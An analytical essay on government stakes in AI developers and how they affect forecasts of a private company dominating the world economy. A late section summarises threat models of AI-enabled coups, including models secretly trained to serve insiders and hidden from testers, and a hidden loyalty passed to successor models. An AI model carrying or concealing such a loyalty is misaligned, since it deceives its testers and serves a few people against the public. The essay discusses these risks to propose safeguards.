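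The holdings also differ in ways that a single total hides. The Pentagon has a price guarantee and a supply agreement with MP Materials, as well as shares in it. The Department of Energy let Lithium Americas delay its loan payments in exchange for warrants for 5% of the company. The government has promised IBM $1 billion for a quantum chip factory, and it has a 35% stake in a company that hopes to produce oil in Venezuela. None of these companies is a leading developer of general AI models, so the holdings do not yet affect which leading developers count as private.

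The government has been acquiring shares mostly by negotiating separately with each company. In Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*, Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute points out that the United States has no formal sovereign wealth fund and that a president cannot create one by executive order. Forecasters therefore have no standard contract from which to predict the voting rights of a new holding, and have to check the terms each time.

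### A share of sales without a share of the company

A government can also receive part of a company's income without owning shares in the company. In August 2025 the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain AI chips sold in China, in return for export licences. Later that month Nvidia said the government had not yet published a rule to put this into effect. In December Trump announced he would allow sales of a more powerful Nvidia chip, the H200, in return for 25% of the revenue.

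Suppose Nvidia sells $10 billion of chips in China under an agreement to pay the government 15% of the revenue, and the chips cost $5 billion to make and sell. The government receives $1.5 billion, which is 30% of the $5 billion profit. If the chips had cost $9.5 billion, the government would still get $1.5 billion, and Nvidia would lose $1 billion. A shareholder usually gets nothing from a business that makes a loss, so the payment is more like a sales tax than a dividend.

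The payment gives officials no votes and doesn't let them choose Nvidia's directors or products. Their power over the company comes from the export licence, which they can refuse. The agreement may even make refusal less likely, because the government would lose income by blocking the sales. A company that paid the same share on everything it sold would still count as private.

### Proposals for AI developers

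People who agree on little else support giving the public a stake in AI developers. In June 2026, Trump described "concepts where pieces could be given to the American public" (Deutscher 2026, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*). By then, White House officials had been discussing the idea with OpenAI's Sam Altman for more than a year. Under the plan, OpenAI would donate shares to an investment fund, which could pay a dividend to American households.

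In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had suggested the government take a 5% stake in the company, and that the government might take the same share of other leading developers. The talks were at an early stage, and the plan might need an act of Congress. No agreement appears to have followed by early December. At their November valuations, 5% of OpenAI would be worth $62.5 billion and 5% of Anthropic about $90 billion.

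Officials disagreed about where to put the shares. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to use them for "Trump accounts", investment accounts for American children, while Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund, according to TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants*. The choice matters for control because a sovereign wealth fund would keep all the votes in one place, where a government could use them. If the shares went into millions of children's accounts, fund managers or the families would probably hold the votes, and the government might have none.

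Anthropic has announced a fund that would give the government no shares or votes. In October it committed 5% of its shares to a "public benefit fund", subject to shareholders' approval, and it could add another 2% each time the company's value rose by half above a set level. Anthropic would wholly own the fund, according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026). The fund could pay for charities or send money to particular groups of people.

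#### The Sanders bill

U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would give the public a 50% stake in companies with more than $200 million a year in sales from AI services, data centres, computing equipment or advanced robotics. Each company would pay the Treasury a one-time tax in newly issued shares. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* gives the example of a company with 100 shares, which would have to issue 100 more and give them all to the government.

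The new shares would have to match the existing ones class by class, so that a founder couldn't hand over ordinary shares and keep the ones with ten votes each. A founder who held 60% of the votes before the tax would hold 30% afterwards, and the state would hold 50%. The rule would be hard to apply to the special share that Anthropic's founders direct, because if the company issued a second one to the Treasury, the two couldn't both carry 50.1% of the votes.

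A seven-member commission would vote the government's shares. The president would appoint its members from lists supplied by leaders of Congress, with the Senate's approval, and could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The commission would put as many representatives on each company's board as the government's shares allowed. These representatives would promote workers' welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and financial soundness, even at the expense of the other shareholders, who could not sue them for it.

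Exactly 50% of the votes is not a majority, and an early outline of the plan gave the public "equal board seats", according to Fortune (2026). But the commission would usually have a majority of the votes cast, because many shareholders never vote. If the owners of four-fifths of the other shares voted, the government would cast 50 of every 90 votes, or 56%. Most large American companies use voting rules that let a majority of the votes cast elect every director, so the commission could fill the whole board. A company that underpaid the tax would have to raise the government's stake to 60%, which is a majority even if every shareholder votes.

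The companies would no longer count as private, even though the commission would be independent of the president, because it would be part of the Treasury and control by any public body counts. The exclusion would therefore remove nearly every large American AI company from the forecasts at once. However, the bill forbids the commission to coordinate competing companies, so the state would control each of them without being allowed to run them as one. Companies with other businesses, such as Google, would also have to separate their AI work within 90 days, which would change what a forecast was about regardless of who controlled the company.

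The bill is a long way from becoming law. Sanders introduced it on 18 June 2026, and in August it was still in the Senate Finance Committee, according to BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026). It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so Sanders would have to introduce it again. The Democrats won control of the next Congress in November, which may improve its chances of a hearing. But Trump could veto it, and shareholders would surely argue in court that a tax of half a company is a taking that requires compensation.

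Trump has said that he and Sanders "aren't that far apart" on the economics, but they differ much more on control. Sanders wants the government to use its votes to block decisions it considers harmful, while the plan Trump discussed with Altman was mostly a way to share the profits.

#### Nvidia

In December 2026 Semafor reported that Trump was seriously considering a government stake in Nvidia. He had not raised the idea with the company, according to The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake*. He had told CNBC on 23 November that he would have "loved" to take a stake but was worried about legal problems, such as accusations of insider trading. Trump personally owns Nvidia shares worth tens of millions of dollars, according to CBS News.

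The Intel deal would be hard to repeat with Nvidia, which has no comparable federal grants to convert into shares. The $8.9 billion that bought 9.9% of Intel would buy less than 0.2% of Nvidia at a valuation of $5 trillion, which the company first reached in October 2025. For a similar stake, the government would need a huge sum from Congress, or Nvidia would have to give the shares away.

### How much power does 5% give?

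A state with a 5% stake can decide a shareholder vote when the other shareholders are almost evenly split. The Banzhaf measure is the probability that the state is decisive if every other shareholder votes for or against a proposal at random, with equal chances. The state is decisive if the margin between the two sides is smaller than its own stake. The measure is named after John Banzhaf, an American lawyer who used it in the 1960s to criticise unfair voting systems.

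Suppose 1,000 shareholders each own an equal part of the other 95%:

1. Each of them has 95% ÷ 1,000 = 0.095% of the votes.
2. With 1,000 coin tosses, the standard deviation of the difference between heads and tails is √1,000, or about 32. This is a measure of how large the difference typically is.
3. The standard deviation of the margin is therefore 32 × 0.095, or about 3 percentage points.
4. The state's 5 points are about 1.66 standard deviations. In the bell-shaped normal distribution, which fits 1,000 coin tosses very well, about 90% of results are closer to zero than that.

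The state would therefore decide about 90% of votes while owning a twentieth of the company.

Now suppose only ten shareholders own the other 95%, with 9.5% each. If they split five against five, the margin is zero and the state decides. If they split six against four, the margin is 19 points, and the state's 5% can't change the result. If each shareholder votes by coin toss, 252 of the 1,024 possible outcomes are an even split, so the state is decisive about 25% of the time. Raising its stake to 9.9% would not change this, because the others would still own about 9% each and a split of six against four would leave a margin of 18 points.

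The 90% figure depends heavily on the assumption that shareholders have no common opinion, but most of them support the board on most questions. If each of the 1,000 shareholders has a 60% chance of voting with the board instead of 50%, the board's average lead is 19 points, with a standard deviation still close to 3. The state is decisive only if the lead falls below 5 points, and the chance of that is about one in a million.

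The state's power disappears if someone else has a majority of the votes. A founder with 51% wins even if everyone else votes the other way. The state's power also disappears if it has promised to vote with the board, because it then can't choose which side to help.

| Owners of the other votes | State's stake | Chance that the state is decisive |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 equal holders who vote at random | 5% | About 90% |
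| The same 1,000, each with a 60% chance of backing the board | 5% | About one in a million |
| Ten equal holders who vote at random | 5% or 9.9% | About 25% |
| A founder with 51% and any number of others | 5% | 0% |
| Anyone, if the state must vote with the board | Any minority | 0% |

The leading AI developers are mostly in the fourth row. OpenAI's non-profit foundation can appoint all of the company's directors. Mark Zuckerberg has a majority of the votes at Meta, and in 2025 Larry Page and Sergey Brin together had just over half at Alphabet, Google's parent. Anthropic's founders can outvote everyone else on key matters. OpenAI's proposal would therefore give the government valuable income but almost no power, which may be part of its appeal to the companies.

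Even when a state's shares do decide a vote, the state has much less than control of the company. Shareholders rarely vote on what a company should build or charge. They usually accept or reject what the directors propose, so a state could decide 90% of these votes without any of them concerning the next AI model.

### One per cent and a seat on the board

Chinese state bodies have taken much smaller stakes with larger rights. In 2021 a company owned by several of them, including a fund linked to the internet regulator, bought 1% of Beijing ByteDance Technology, a ByteDance unit that holds licences for the group's Chinese video and news apps. In return the buyer could appoint one of the unit's three directors, and it chose an official with a background at the regulator. State investors made similar deals with a unit of the social network Weibo in 2020 and a media unit of Alibaba in 2023.

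The calculation for shareholders also works for a board. If the other two directors vote at random, they disagree half the time and the state's director decides, which is a lot of influence for a 1% stake. But if both answer to the same private owner, they will normally vote together, and the state's director will not affect the result. The seat is still useful because a director sees the company's plans before they are carried out. The US government has no right to a board seat at Intel, although its stake there is ten times as large.

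Press reports say that the state-appointed director of the ByteDance unit also has special rights over content on the unit's apps. But one director of three can't set general policy alone, and the state's special share is in the unit, not in the parent company, which is owned by its founder, staff and investors from around the world. No public evidence shows that the director decides which AI models ByteDance trains. The special share makes ByteDance's independence more doubtful, but it isn't enough to exclude the company from forecasts of private economic power. A right to veto any decision of the parent company's board would be enough to exclude it.

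India has also reportedly shown interest in a stake in Sarvam AI, the start-up it chose to build a national language model. The size of the stake and any attached rights are unclear. A small, ordinary shareholding would leave Sarvam private, but the Indian government already has more influence over the company through the chips it supplies than such a stake would give it. If it received shares as payment for those chips, it would be worth checking whether the contract also gave officials a say over what Sarvam trained on them.

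### Which holdings leave a company private

| Holding | Share of income | Votes | Special rights | Private? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and AMD's chip payments | 15% or more of certain sales | None | None | Yes |
| Intel | 9.9% | 9.9%, mostly promised to the board | Warrant tied to one decision | Yes |
| OpenAI's proposal | 5% | At most 5%, with little effect | None reported | Yes |
| US Steel | None | None | One director, and vetoes over plants, jobs and investment | Yes, but a close case |
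| ByteDance's Beijing unit | 1% of the unit | 1% of the unit | One director of three, and reported rights over content | Yes, with less certainty |
| The Sanders bill | 50% | 50%, usually a majority of those cast | As many directors as the votes can elect | No |

A company with a state shareholder counts as private if the state cannot win shareholder votes by itself, it cannot appoint most of the directors, and its vetoes leave the company with real choices about what to train and sell.

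A company can fail the first condition even if the state owns less than half of it. If the owners of only 60% of the other shares voted, a state with 40% of the votes would have a majority of those cast (40 of 76 percentage points). If the other owners were as scattered as in the accountants' example of a 48% holder, the state could elect the board year after year, and the company should be excluded. If one private investor held 45%, the same 40% would give the state much less control.

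Voting promises also need checking, because contracts can change. Reuters noted that Trump told Fortune he "should have asked for more" from Intel. The government could buy more shares, or ask Intel to release it from its promise to support the board. Even if it could vote freely, it would still be far from control with 9.9% of the votes. Such a promise matters much more when the government's holding is large, because ending it could immediately give the state control of the company.

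Holdings by different governments should normally be counted separately. If the United States, Saudi Arabia and Abu Dhabi each owned 20% of a developer, states would own 60% of it, but none of them could run it alone. Statisticians ask whether a government controls a company, and three governments that disagree about its strategy don't count as one. If the three agreed to vote together, they would jointly control the company, and a forecast about private power should leave it out even though no single government had a majority.

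## How the exclusion changes the forecast

How much the exclusion lowers a forecast depends on how a company could come to dominate the world economy and what governments would do as it grew. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, sketched one way a company could become that dominant in an appendix to his 2025 essay on whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world.

### How one company could outgrow the world

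In Davidson's scenario, a company first gets a monopoly on the most advanced AI by automating AI research before its rivals do. It then protects its lead by buying up most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for favourable rules, or even sabotaging competitors. By then, AI would do far more mental work than people, so the company would control nearly all of the world's mental work.

To produce more than half of the world's output, the company would also need factories, machines and vehicles. Davidson puts the world's stock of such physical capital at about $400 trillion, which is four times a yearly world output of $100 trillion. Spending $1 trillion a year would not buy enough of it. The company would have to build machines that build more machines, and do so before a rival developed equally good AI. Davidson assumes, generously in his view, that it starts with $1 trillion of capital and has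 nine months. If the capital doubles every month, the company ends up with more than everyone else:

$1 trillion × 2^9 = $512 trillion

With today's gross world product of about $120 trillion, the same method gives the rest of the world $480 trillion, so nine doublings would still be just enough.

Davidson thinks such fast growth is unlikely immediately after AGI. He expects physical capital to double about once a year at first, which would turn $1 trillion into only $1.7 trillion in nine months. At that rate, reaching $400 trillion would take more than eight and a half years, even if nobody else built anything. To reach it within the five years that Metaculus allows, the company would have to double its capital every seven months and keep its lead in AI throughout.

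Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* explains that factories would lag behind software because physical tasks are more varied than AI research and data on how people do them is expensive to collect. Growth could still eventually become fast enough for the amount of physical labour to double in days or weeks. A company in a hurry would also need help from the businesses that already own the machines and know how to run them.

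Davidson now thinks his scenario should start after a "software intelligence explosion", a period in which AI rapidly improves its own software, because the AI would then be much more capable than the first AGI. He therefore finds fast enough doubling more plausible, though his essay still calls the whole scenario unlikely. Daniel Kokotajlo, replying to Forethought, thought a leader could pull away more easily. He argued that if its economy moved 100 times faster than normal, rivals with human engineers could not copy its products before they became obsolete. Davidson agreed that this was plausible while rivals had much weaker AI, but thought they could catch up if building factories took many years.

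Davidson says the company would have to do all this "without government intervention". He expects it to lobby hard, fight antitrust cases in court and try to make the government depend on its services. The government would still have strong reasons to step in, because a company with that many factories could also make weapons.

The exclusion applies if the government takes over the company and lets it keep growing, because the dominant company would then not be private. If the government broke the company up instead, no company would dominate, so there would be nothing to exclude. Government help could also make dominance more likely. In his reply to Kokotajlo, Davidson said a single project had a better chance of outgrowing the world if it had a monopoly on AI in the United States and the government's support. That company would count as private until the government gained effective control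 of it in return for its support.

### Two probabilities in one

A forecast with the exclusion is the product of two probabilities:

chance of private dominance = chance that a company becomes dominant × chance that it is still private when it does

Suppose a company has a 10% chance of becoming dominant, and a dominant company has a 40% chance of being private. The forecast is then 10% × 40% = 4%.

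| Outcome | Probability | Does the forecast come true? |
|---|---|---|
| A private company dominates | 4% | Yes |
| A company dominates under a government's control | 6% | No |
| No company dominates | 90% | No |

The world economy has a 90% chance of staying free of a dominant company and a 6% chance of being dominated by a company that a government runs. The 4% forecast excludes the government-run case, so someone who sees only that figure might conclude that the chance of no dominant company is 96%.

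Readers can't recover the chance of dominance and the chance of staying private from their product alone. A forecast of 4% could come from a 5% chance of dominance and an 80% chance of staying private, or from 40% and 10%. These describe very different futures, so it would help if forecasters published both numbers.

The forecast should use the chance that a company stays private once it has become dominant. A government may be likely to leave a typical AI developer alone but very unlikely to do the same for one that produces half of all output. A forecaster who starts from Davidson's "unlikely" should also not reduce it again by the full chance of a government takeover, because his judgment already takes into account how hard it would be to avoid government intervention, and the same risk would be counted twice.

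### A race between growth and takeover

The product doesn't account for timing. A government may take over a company before or after it becomes dominant, or never. In a simple model, private dominance occurs at a yearly rate *a* and a takeover at a yearly rate *b*. A small rate is close to the probability for one year, so a rate of 0.02 means a chance of about 2%.

The chance that neither has happened after T years is e^(−(a+b)T), where e is about 2.718. Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance that at least one has happened. Private dominance comes first in a fraction a/(a+b) of those cases, so its probability is:

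P = a/(a+b) × (1 − e^(−(a+b)T))

The table shows the results for five years with *a* at 0.02.

| Takeover rate *b* | Private dominance comes first | Takeover comes first | Neither happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5% | 0% | 90.5% |
| 0.05 | 8.4% | 21.1% | 70.5% |
| 0.30 | 5.0% | 74.8% | 20.2% |

Even when a takeover comes first three times out of four, the chance of private dominance falls only by about half. This figure understates the effect of takeovers because it assumes constant rates. Under that assumption, a company is as likely to become dominant in the first year, when it has hardly been at risk of a takeover, as in any later year in which neither event has happened yet. A real company would have to grow for years while the government watched, and growth makes a takeover more likely because a larger company matters more for tax, jobs and defence, and its owners have more power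 that others might want to limit.

Suppose a company needs five years to become dominant, and its annual risk of a government takeover rises from 2% in the first year to 5%, 15%, 35% and finally 60%. Its chance of staying private throughout is 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.65 × 0.40, or 21%. A forecaster who applied the first year's 2% risk to all five years would get 90%. If the company would otherwise have a 10% chance of dominance, the forecast should be about 2%, but this forecaster would put it at 9%.

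There is some evidence that governments take more interest in AI companies as they grow. When President Trump and Senator Sanders both backed public stakes in AI companies in June 2026, Anthropic's annualized revenue was approaching $47 billion, 47 times its level in early 2025, according to Fortune (2026). The bill from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders explicitly makes size a condition, with a $200 million threshold that a company would pass long before it dominated any market.

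But the risk of government control does not necessarily keep rising as a company grows. A very large company is too expensive to buy, and a government that relies on its services may be afraid to confront it. The owners could be most at risk midway through the company's growth, when it is big enough to worry officials but not yet strong enough to resist them.

Fast progress in AI may also raise both rates together. Suppose there is an even chance of a slow world, where *a* is 0 and *b* is 0.02, or a fast world, where *a* is 0.04 and *b* is 0.58. The average rates are 0.02 and 0.30, as in the last row of the table, but the chance of private dominance is 3.1% instead of 5.0%. A company can become dominant only in the fast world, where a government is also more likely to take it over.

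### Published estimates of government control

In autumn 2025, 82 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 20% chance that the US government would take control of a US AI company before 2029 (*Will the US government take control of any US AI company*, 2025). By June 2026 the estimate was 23%, from 111 forecasters, according to the related questions listed with Metaculus' *US restricts compute before 2026?*.

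Kalshi's contract on "operational control" runs a year longer. It stood at 37% on 18 March 2026, according to PredictMarketCap's *Will the US government take control of any AI company or project*. Octagon AI reports that it ranged from 34% to 43% in April. The highest estimates come from Manifold, where traders in September 2025 saw a 78% chance of soft nationalisation and a 47% chance of hard nationalisation for at least one leading developer by the start of 2030.

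Converting the estimates into constant yearly rates makes them easier to compare. Each rate is −ln(1 − p) divided by the number of years left, where p is the estimated probability.

| Site and event | Date of estimate | Deadline | Probability | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, control | Autumn 2025 | End of 2028 | 20% | 0.07 |
| Metaculus, control | June 2026 | End of 2028 | 23% | 0.10 |
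| Kalshi, operational control | April 2026 | End of 2029 | 40% | 0.14 |
| Manifold, hard nationalisation | September 2025 | End of 2029 | 47% | 0.15 |
| Manifold, soft nationalisation | September 2025 | End of 2029 | 78% | 0.35 |

The yearly rate of takeover implied by the Metaculus forecast rose by about half, because the forecast went from 20% to 23% even though less time was left for a takeover.

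Current figures range from 23% on Metaculus to 78% for soft nationalisation on Manifold, a gap of 55 percentage points. Different dates account for about 8 points, because extending the Metaculus forecast by one year at the same rate would raise it to 31%. Different definitions account for at least 31 points, because Manifold's figure for hard nationalisation is 47%, with the same traders, companies and deadline. The remaining 16 points are the difference between the adjusted Metaculus figure and Manifold's 47%.

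The 16-point gap is probably due less to definitions than to the two sites having different forecasters and few people trading on Manifold. Hard nationalisation is a very demanding test, so it should be less likely than control of any company or project, which the Metaculus question covers.

Wording can change forecasts just as much on other subjects. In March 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* compared two questions about whether the American midterm elections would be free and fair. Manifold traders gave a 41% chance that they would not be, while Metaculus forecasters gave a 92% chance that they would. The Metaculus question could resolve as yes even if observers reported isolated problems.

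Thin trading is a serious weakness in the markets on government control. Octagon AI counted only 419 contracts traded on Kalshi. Each pays a dollar, so the winners would share $419. The price fell nine points on 16 April and rose nine points two days later, with no known cause. On Manifold, only nine people had traded play money on the nationalisation question. An earlier copy of the page shows that the prices for xAI and for developers not listed by name moved by at most two points between January and September 2025.

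Some of the prices also contradict each other. Manifold traders gave Anthropic a 25% chance of hard nationalisation. In a separate question with only 14 traders, they gave a 23% chance that the government would take control of Anthropic or its major technologies. Nearly any hard nationalisation would count as taking control, so the second probability should be higher.

Even accurate estimates would need adjusting before anyone put them into the formula:

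- They cover any company, while the exclusion matters only for the one that would have become dominant. Manifold's chance of hard nationalisation is 47% for any developer but between 19% and 30% for each of the four named ones.
- They include rescues. Fortune reported that OpenAI's internal documents projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026. If a developer ran out of money and the government took it over, the markets could resolve as yes, but a failing company was probably not about to dominate the world economy.
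- They end too early. If AGI arrives in November 2030, as Metaculus forecasters expect, the five years that matter begin after every one of these deadlines.

Estimates of other kinds of state involvement can't substitute for an estimate of how likely the exclusion is to apply. Prediction Hunt's *OpenAI Government Stake Hits 64% After Trump-Sanders-Altman Convergence* (2026) reports that the odds of a government stake in OpenAI rose from 18% to 64% in three days in June 2026, but a small stake would not trigger the exclusion. In mid-2026, Metaculus forecasters expected an AGI project on the scale of the Manhattan or Apollo programmes to start in February 2028, but its contractors could stay private. The IAPS workshop's 34% estimate for a government-led project has the same limitation.

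One trader who commented on *Will the US government take control of OpenAI or its major technologies* argued that the government had never taken official control of a social media company, despite the strategic value of such companies, because it didn't need to. That is a good reason to expect more informal influence than formal control, though the government would be far more tempted to take control of a company with half of the world's output than of Facebook.

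The exclusion's effect on the dominance forecast depends heavily on the takeover risk. Suppose the Metaculus question uses the exclusion and its 6% forecast from November 2025 is right. At a constant takeover rate of 0.10, the chance of dominance would be 7.6% if governments never took control of companies, so the exclusion lowers the forecast by less than two percentage points. With the rising risk in the five-year example, where only 21% of companies stay private, the same 6% implies a 29% chance without takeovers. The 6% is also only the median forecast. In October 2024, the median was 7% but the mean was 14.1%, because some of the 32 forecasters gave much higher probabilities than the rest.

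### Wording for the difficult cases

Ambiguous wording can cause trouble. The Nation's *How Prediction Markets Are Taking Control of Everything* describes how Kalshi took $54 million in bets on when Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, would leave power. When he died in an air strike, Kalshi cancelled and refunded the bets, saying it did not allow betting on death. On Polymarket, another betting site, one wager depended on whether Israel had intercepted an Iranian missile. Gamblers pressed a reporter to change his account of the strike, and one threatened to kill him.

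A company's independence is much harder to establish than a death or a missile strike. The table lists proposed wording for five outcomes that a question about private dominance would otherwise leave open.

| Outcome | Proposed wording |
|---|---|
| A government gains control after the company passes the threshold | "Measure output over the 12 months ending five years after AGI. The company is private if no government had effective control of it for more than half of that time." |
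| A government gives up control | "Control ends when the government can no longer direct the company or choose most of its directors without a new law, purchase or agreement." |
| A government controls one division | "Leave out the value added of a division under government control. Leave out the whole company if the rest could not stay in business without that division." |
| A government may have secret control | "Use evidence published within 90 days of the end of the period. If it does not show control, the company is private. Later evidence does not change the answer." |
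| Two or more governments have partial control | "Combine their powers if they act by agreement, or if together they leave the directors unable to make most of the main decisions." |

The forecast depends on when the company must be private. Under the race formula, a company counts if it is private when it becomes dominant, even if a government seizes it a week later. If it must still be private after five years, the probability is (1 − e^(−aT)) × e^(−bT), assuming that becoming dominant doesn't change the takeover risk. With *a* at 0.02, this requirement lowers the forecast from 8.4% to 7.4% when *b* is 0.05, and from 5.0% to 2.1% when *b* is 0.30.

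The proposed wording is a compromise between these two readings. A company that a government seized one month before the end of the year would still count as private, which is awkward for anyone who wants to know who holds power on the last day. But its private owners would have directed most of the output that made it dominant that year, and the classification of that output should not depend only on what happens on a single day.

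The same rule covers a company that a government controls for two years and then releases. The company counts as private if its owners have been back in control for at least half of the final year, even if it grew mostly under government control. The definition of giving up control is needed because a government can easily promise not to use its control. General Motors, for example, would not have become private in 2009 just because the Treasury said it would not interfere with the managers.

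A government takeover of one division could count fully under Kalshi's contract, but in a forecast of dominance it should usually only reduce the output counted as the company's, as a contractor's work on a state project does. If a company produces 70% of GWP and the army controls a division that accounts for 5%, the remaining 65% is still private and dominant.

Secret control is the hardest case, because any rule will sometimes give the wrong answer. Manifold's nationalisation question allows 30 days to clear up doubts and then resolves as no, so an unclear case counts as no nationalisation. If a question about private dominance copied that rule, a dominant company whose independence was in doubt would instead count as government-controlled. The proposed wording presumes that a company is private, so the forecast should be a little higher than the true chance of private dominance. Suppose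 a company has a 10% chance of becoming dominant. If it does, it has a 40% chance of being private, a 50% chance of being openly under government control and a 10% chance of being secretly under it. The true chance of private dominance is then 4%, but the question has a 5% chance of resolving as yes.

Partial control by two governments can leave a company's owners with very little control, even if neither government could run the company alone. Suppose the United States decides which models a developer may release and to whom, while Abu Dhabi owns all of its data centres and decides what it may train on them. The directors can still set prices and hire staff, but they no longer choose the company's main products. Forecasters who assessed each government's control separately might classify this company as private, even though officials make most of its important decisions.

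## Why it matters whether a company or a state holds the power

When governments take control of an AI company, they take over its concentrated power without breaking it up. If the US and Emirati governments together make most of the company's decisions, its directors lose power, but its models can do as much as before, and officials now choose what the models do.

The forecast for private dominance can therefore be low even when there is a high risk that a few people will hold far too much power, through either a government-run company or a government laboratory with no company involved. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the extreme possibility that AI improves so quickly that the first project to build AGI becomes a de facto world government. That project could belong to a company, a country or a group of countries. The checks that could stop its leaders from abusing their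 position depend partly on who it belongs to.

### Checks on companies and on governments

The table lists the main checks on companies and on states that hold this power, and what would probably happen to each check if a government took over a dominant AI company.

| Check | What it normally does | After a government takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | Replace a company's directors | Weaker, because the state can outvote or override them |
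| Competition law | Blocks mergers and breaks up monopolies | Weaker, because the government would be acting against its own project |
| Rivals | Win customers and expose a competitor's faults | Weaker if the government merges them or shuts them out |
| Regulators | Fine a company or ban its product | Weaker, because they answer to the same leaders |
| Courts | Stop unlawful acts by companies and governments | Could go either way |
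| Constitution | Limits what a government may do to people | Stronger, if it binds the company too |
| Public records | Let outsiders see what officials did | Stronger, unless the work is secret |
| Legislature | Controls public money and questions ministers | Stronger, unless the company pays its own way |
| Elections | Replace the government | Stronger, because voters gain a say over the company |

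Some of the checks that a takeover would weaken are already weak. For example, shareholders can't remove Mark Zuckerberg from Meta because he has a majority of the votes.

The checks that should get stronger also have gaps. A legislature's control over funding limits a government only while the government needs that funding. Charles I of England ruled without Parliament for 11 years, until a war with Scotland left him short of money. A president who controlled a company with trillions of dollars in profit might not need to ask Congress for much money, if the law let the company keep its earnings.

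The American constitution's protection of free speech restrains the government but generally not private companies. In 1995 the Supreme Court ruled that it also bound Amtrak, the national passenger railway, because the government had created Amtrak by special law to serve public goals and had permanent authority to appoint most of its directors. In 2017 a federal appeals court ruled that it did not bind Fannie Mae, a mortgage company. Fannie Mae's regulator had been running it under a conservatorship for nearly nine years, but the court did not consider this control permanent. The exclusion for government-controlled companies would cover both Amtrak and Fannie Mae. An AI developer in conservatorship could therefore take orders from officials without being bound by the constitutional limits that normally apply to those officials.

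Secrecy can weaken almost every check on a government. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, notes that only a handful of leaders in Congress knew about the Manhattan Project, and they learned very little. Vice President Harry Truman did not know about it until President Roosevelt died. Voters could hardly hold anyone to account for a project kept this secret.

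A private company can also check the state by refusing to help it, though one company's refusal does little if a rival agrees to help instead. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, which a nationalised Anthropic could not have done. But OpenAI agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network on the day that President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman answers questions on new Pentagon deal*. OpenAI said its agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force, so the government may have accepted some limits after all.

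### Three routes to a seizure of power

Seizing a country by force has always required the help of many people. In August 1991, hardline Soviet leaders tried to take power in Moscow and failed within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought argue that advanced AI could replace the people a coup depends on, allowing a very small group, or even one person, to carry one out, including in an established democracy. The paper describes three ways this could happen.

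| Route | How it works | Where it starts |
|---|---|---|
| Open loyalty | A head of state or general replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. | In a government |
| Secret loyalty | The leaders of an AI project train its systems to serve them, and hide this from testers until the army relies on the systems. | In a company, but a government has to deploy the systems |
| Exclusive access | A few insiders keep the best AI for hacking, persuasion, strategy and weapons design to themselves. | In either, and most dangerous when the two work together |

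Open loyalty is the route that government control makes easier. A private developer could train its models to refuse illegal orders and could decline to remove that training. If the president could dismiss the developer's leaders, this obstacle would be much smaller.

It is less clear whether government control would raise or lower the risk of secret loyalty. A government that ran the developer could put its own inspectors inside, and they might catch a chief executive who was tampering with the models. But officials could also tamper with the models themselves, and fewer outsiders would be qualified to notice. Developers increasingly use AI to build its successors, so a model with a secret loyalty could pass it on even after the people who put it there had left.

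Exclusive access brings the company and the state closest together. A company has the models and the experts, while a government has the soldiers, the intelligence and the legal authority. A chief executive who wanted to seize power alone would have to acquire weapons, perhaps by building them in the company's factories, and a president would have to get the best models. An alliance would solve both problems.

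Nobody has carried out a coup in any of these ways, so the argument rests on what future AI might be able to do. Davidson and his colleagues propose fairly modest remedies. They want developers to audit models for hidden loyalties and give several outside organisations access to the best ones. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. A government that had merged the suppliers into one could no longer do this.

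### One Western project or several

Some people want such a merger. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) tentatively concludes that it would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. The paper also cautions against being very confident that a merger would be good.

One argument for a single project is that companies afraid of losing a race may neglect safety. A single project would have no Western rival to fear, although teams inside it might still compete. Forethought replies that regulation could also slow several companies down, and that competition sometimes improves safety. For example, companies look for faults in each other's systems and may publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals.

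One reader objected that every extra project is another chance for something to go wrong. If each project independently has a 10% chance of building an AI that escapes human control, the chance that at least one of five does so is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. But the chances are unlikely to be independent, because once one developer finds an affordable way to make AI safe, others can copy it, and regulators can require them to. The calculation also assumes that a merged project would be no more dangerous than any of the five, which is doubtful if it had all their chips.

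A second argument is that a project combining all Western computing power might get far enough ahead of China to pause for safety work at the critical moment. But China might respond by merging its own developers, and the Western project might lose time to bureaucracy. Politicians who had justified the project as a way to beat China would also find it awkward to order a pause.

The security case for a merger is also mixed. One project has fewer systems to protect and could use the government's best defences, but it would be a more valuable target and might attract more serious attacks. The merger is therefore more likely to keep dangerous models from criminals and small states than from China, which has the resources and would have a stronger motive to steal them. A government could also help several companies protect themselves without merging them.

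These benefits are uncertain, and a single project would remove the rivals that sell similar AI to everyone else and have the expertise to expose abuses. It would also bring the developer closer to the government, partly because a president can work much more closely with one project than with five.

Good design might help if the central project did only the expensive first stage of training, then shared its models with many private companies that would adapt and sell them. Forethought doubts that such limits would hold, because the project could abandon them once it became powerful. As a monopoly, the project would have no competitors forcing it to sell its best products to survive, so it would share them only as long as its rules required it to.

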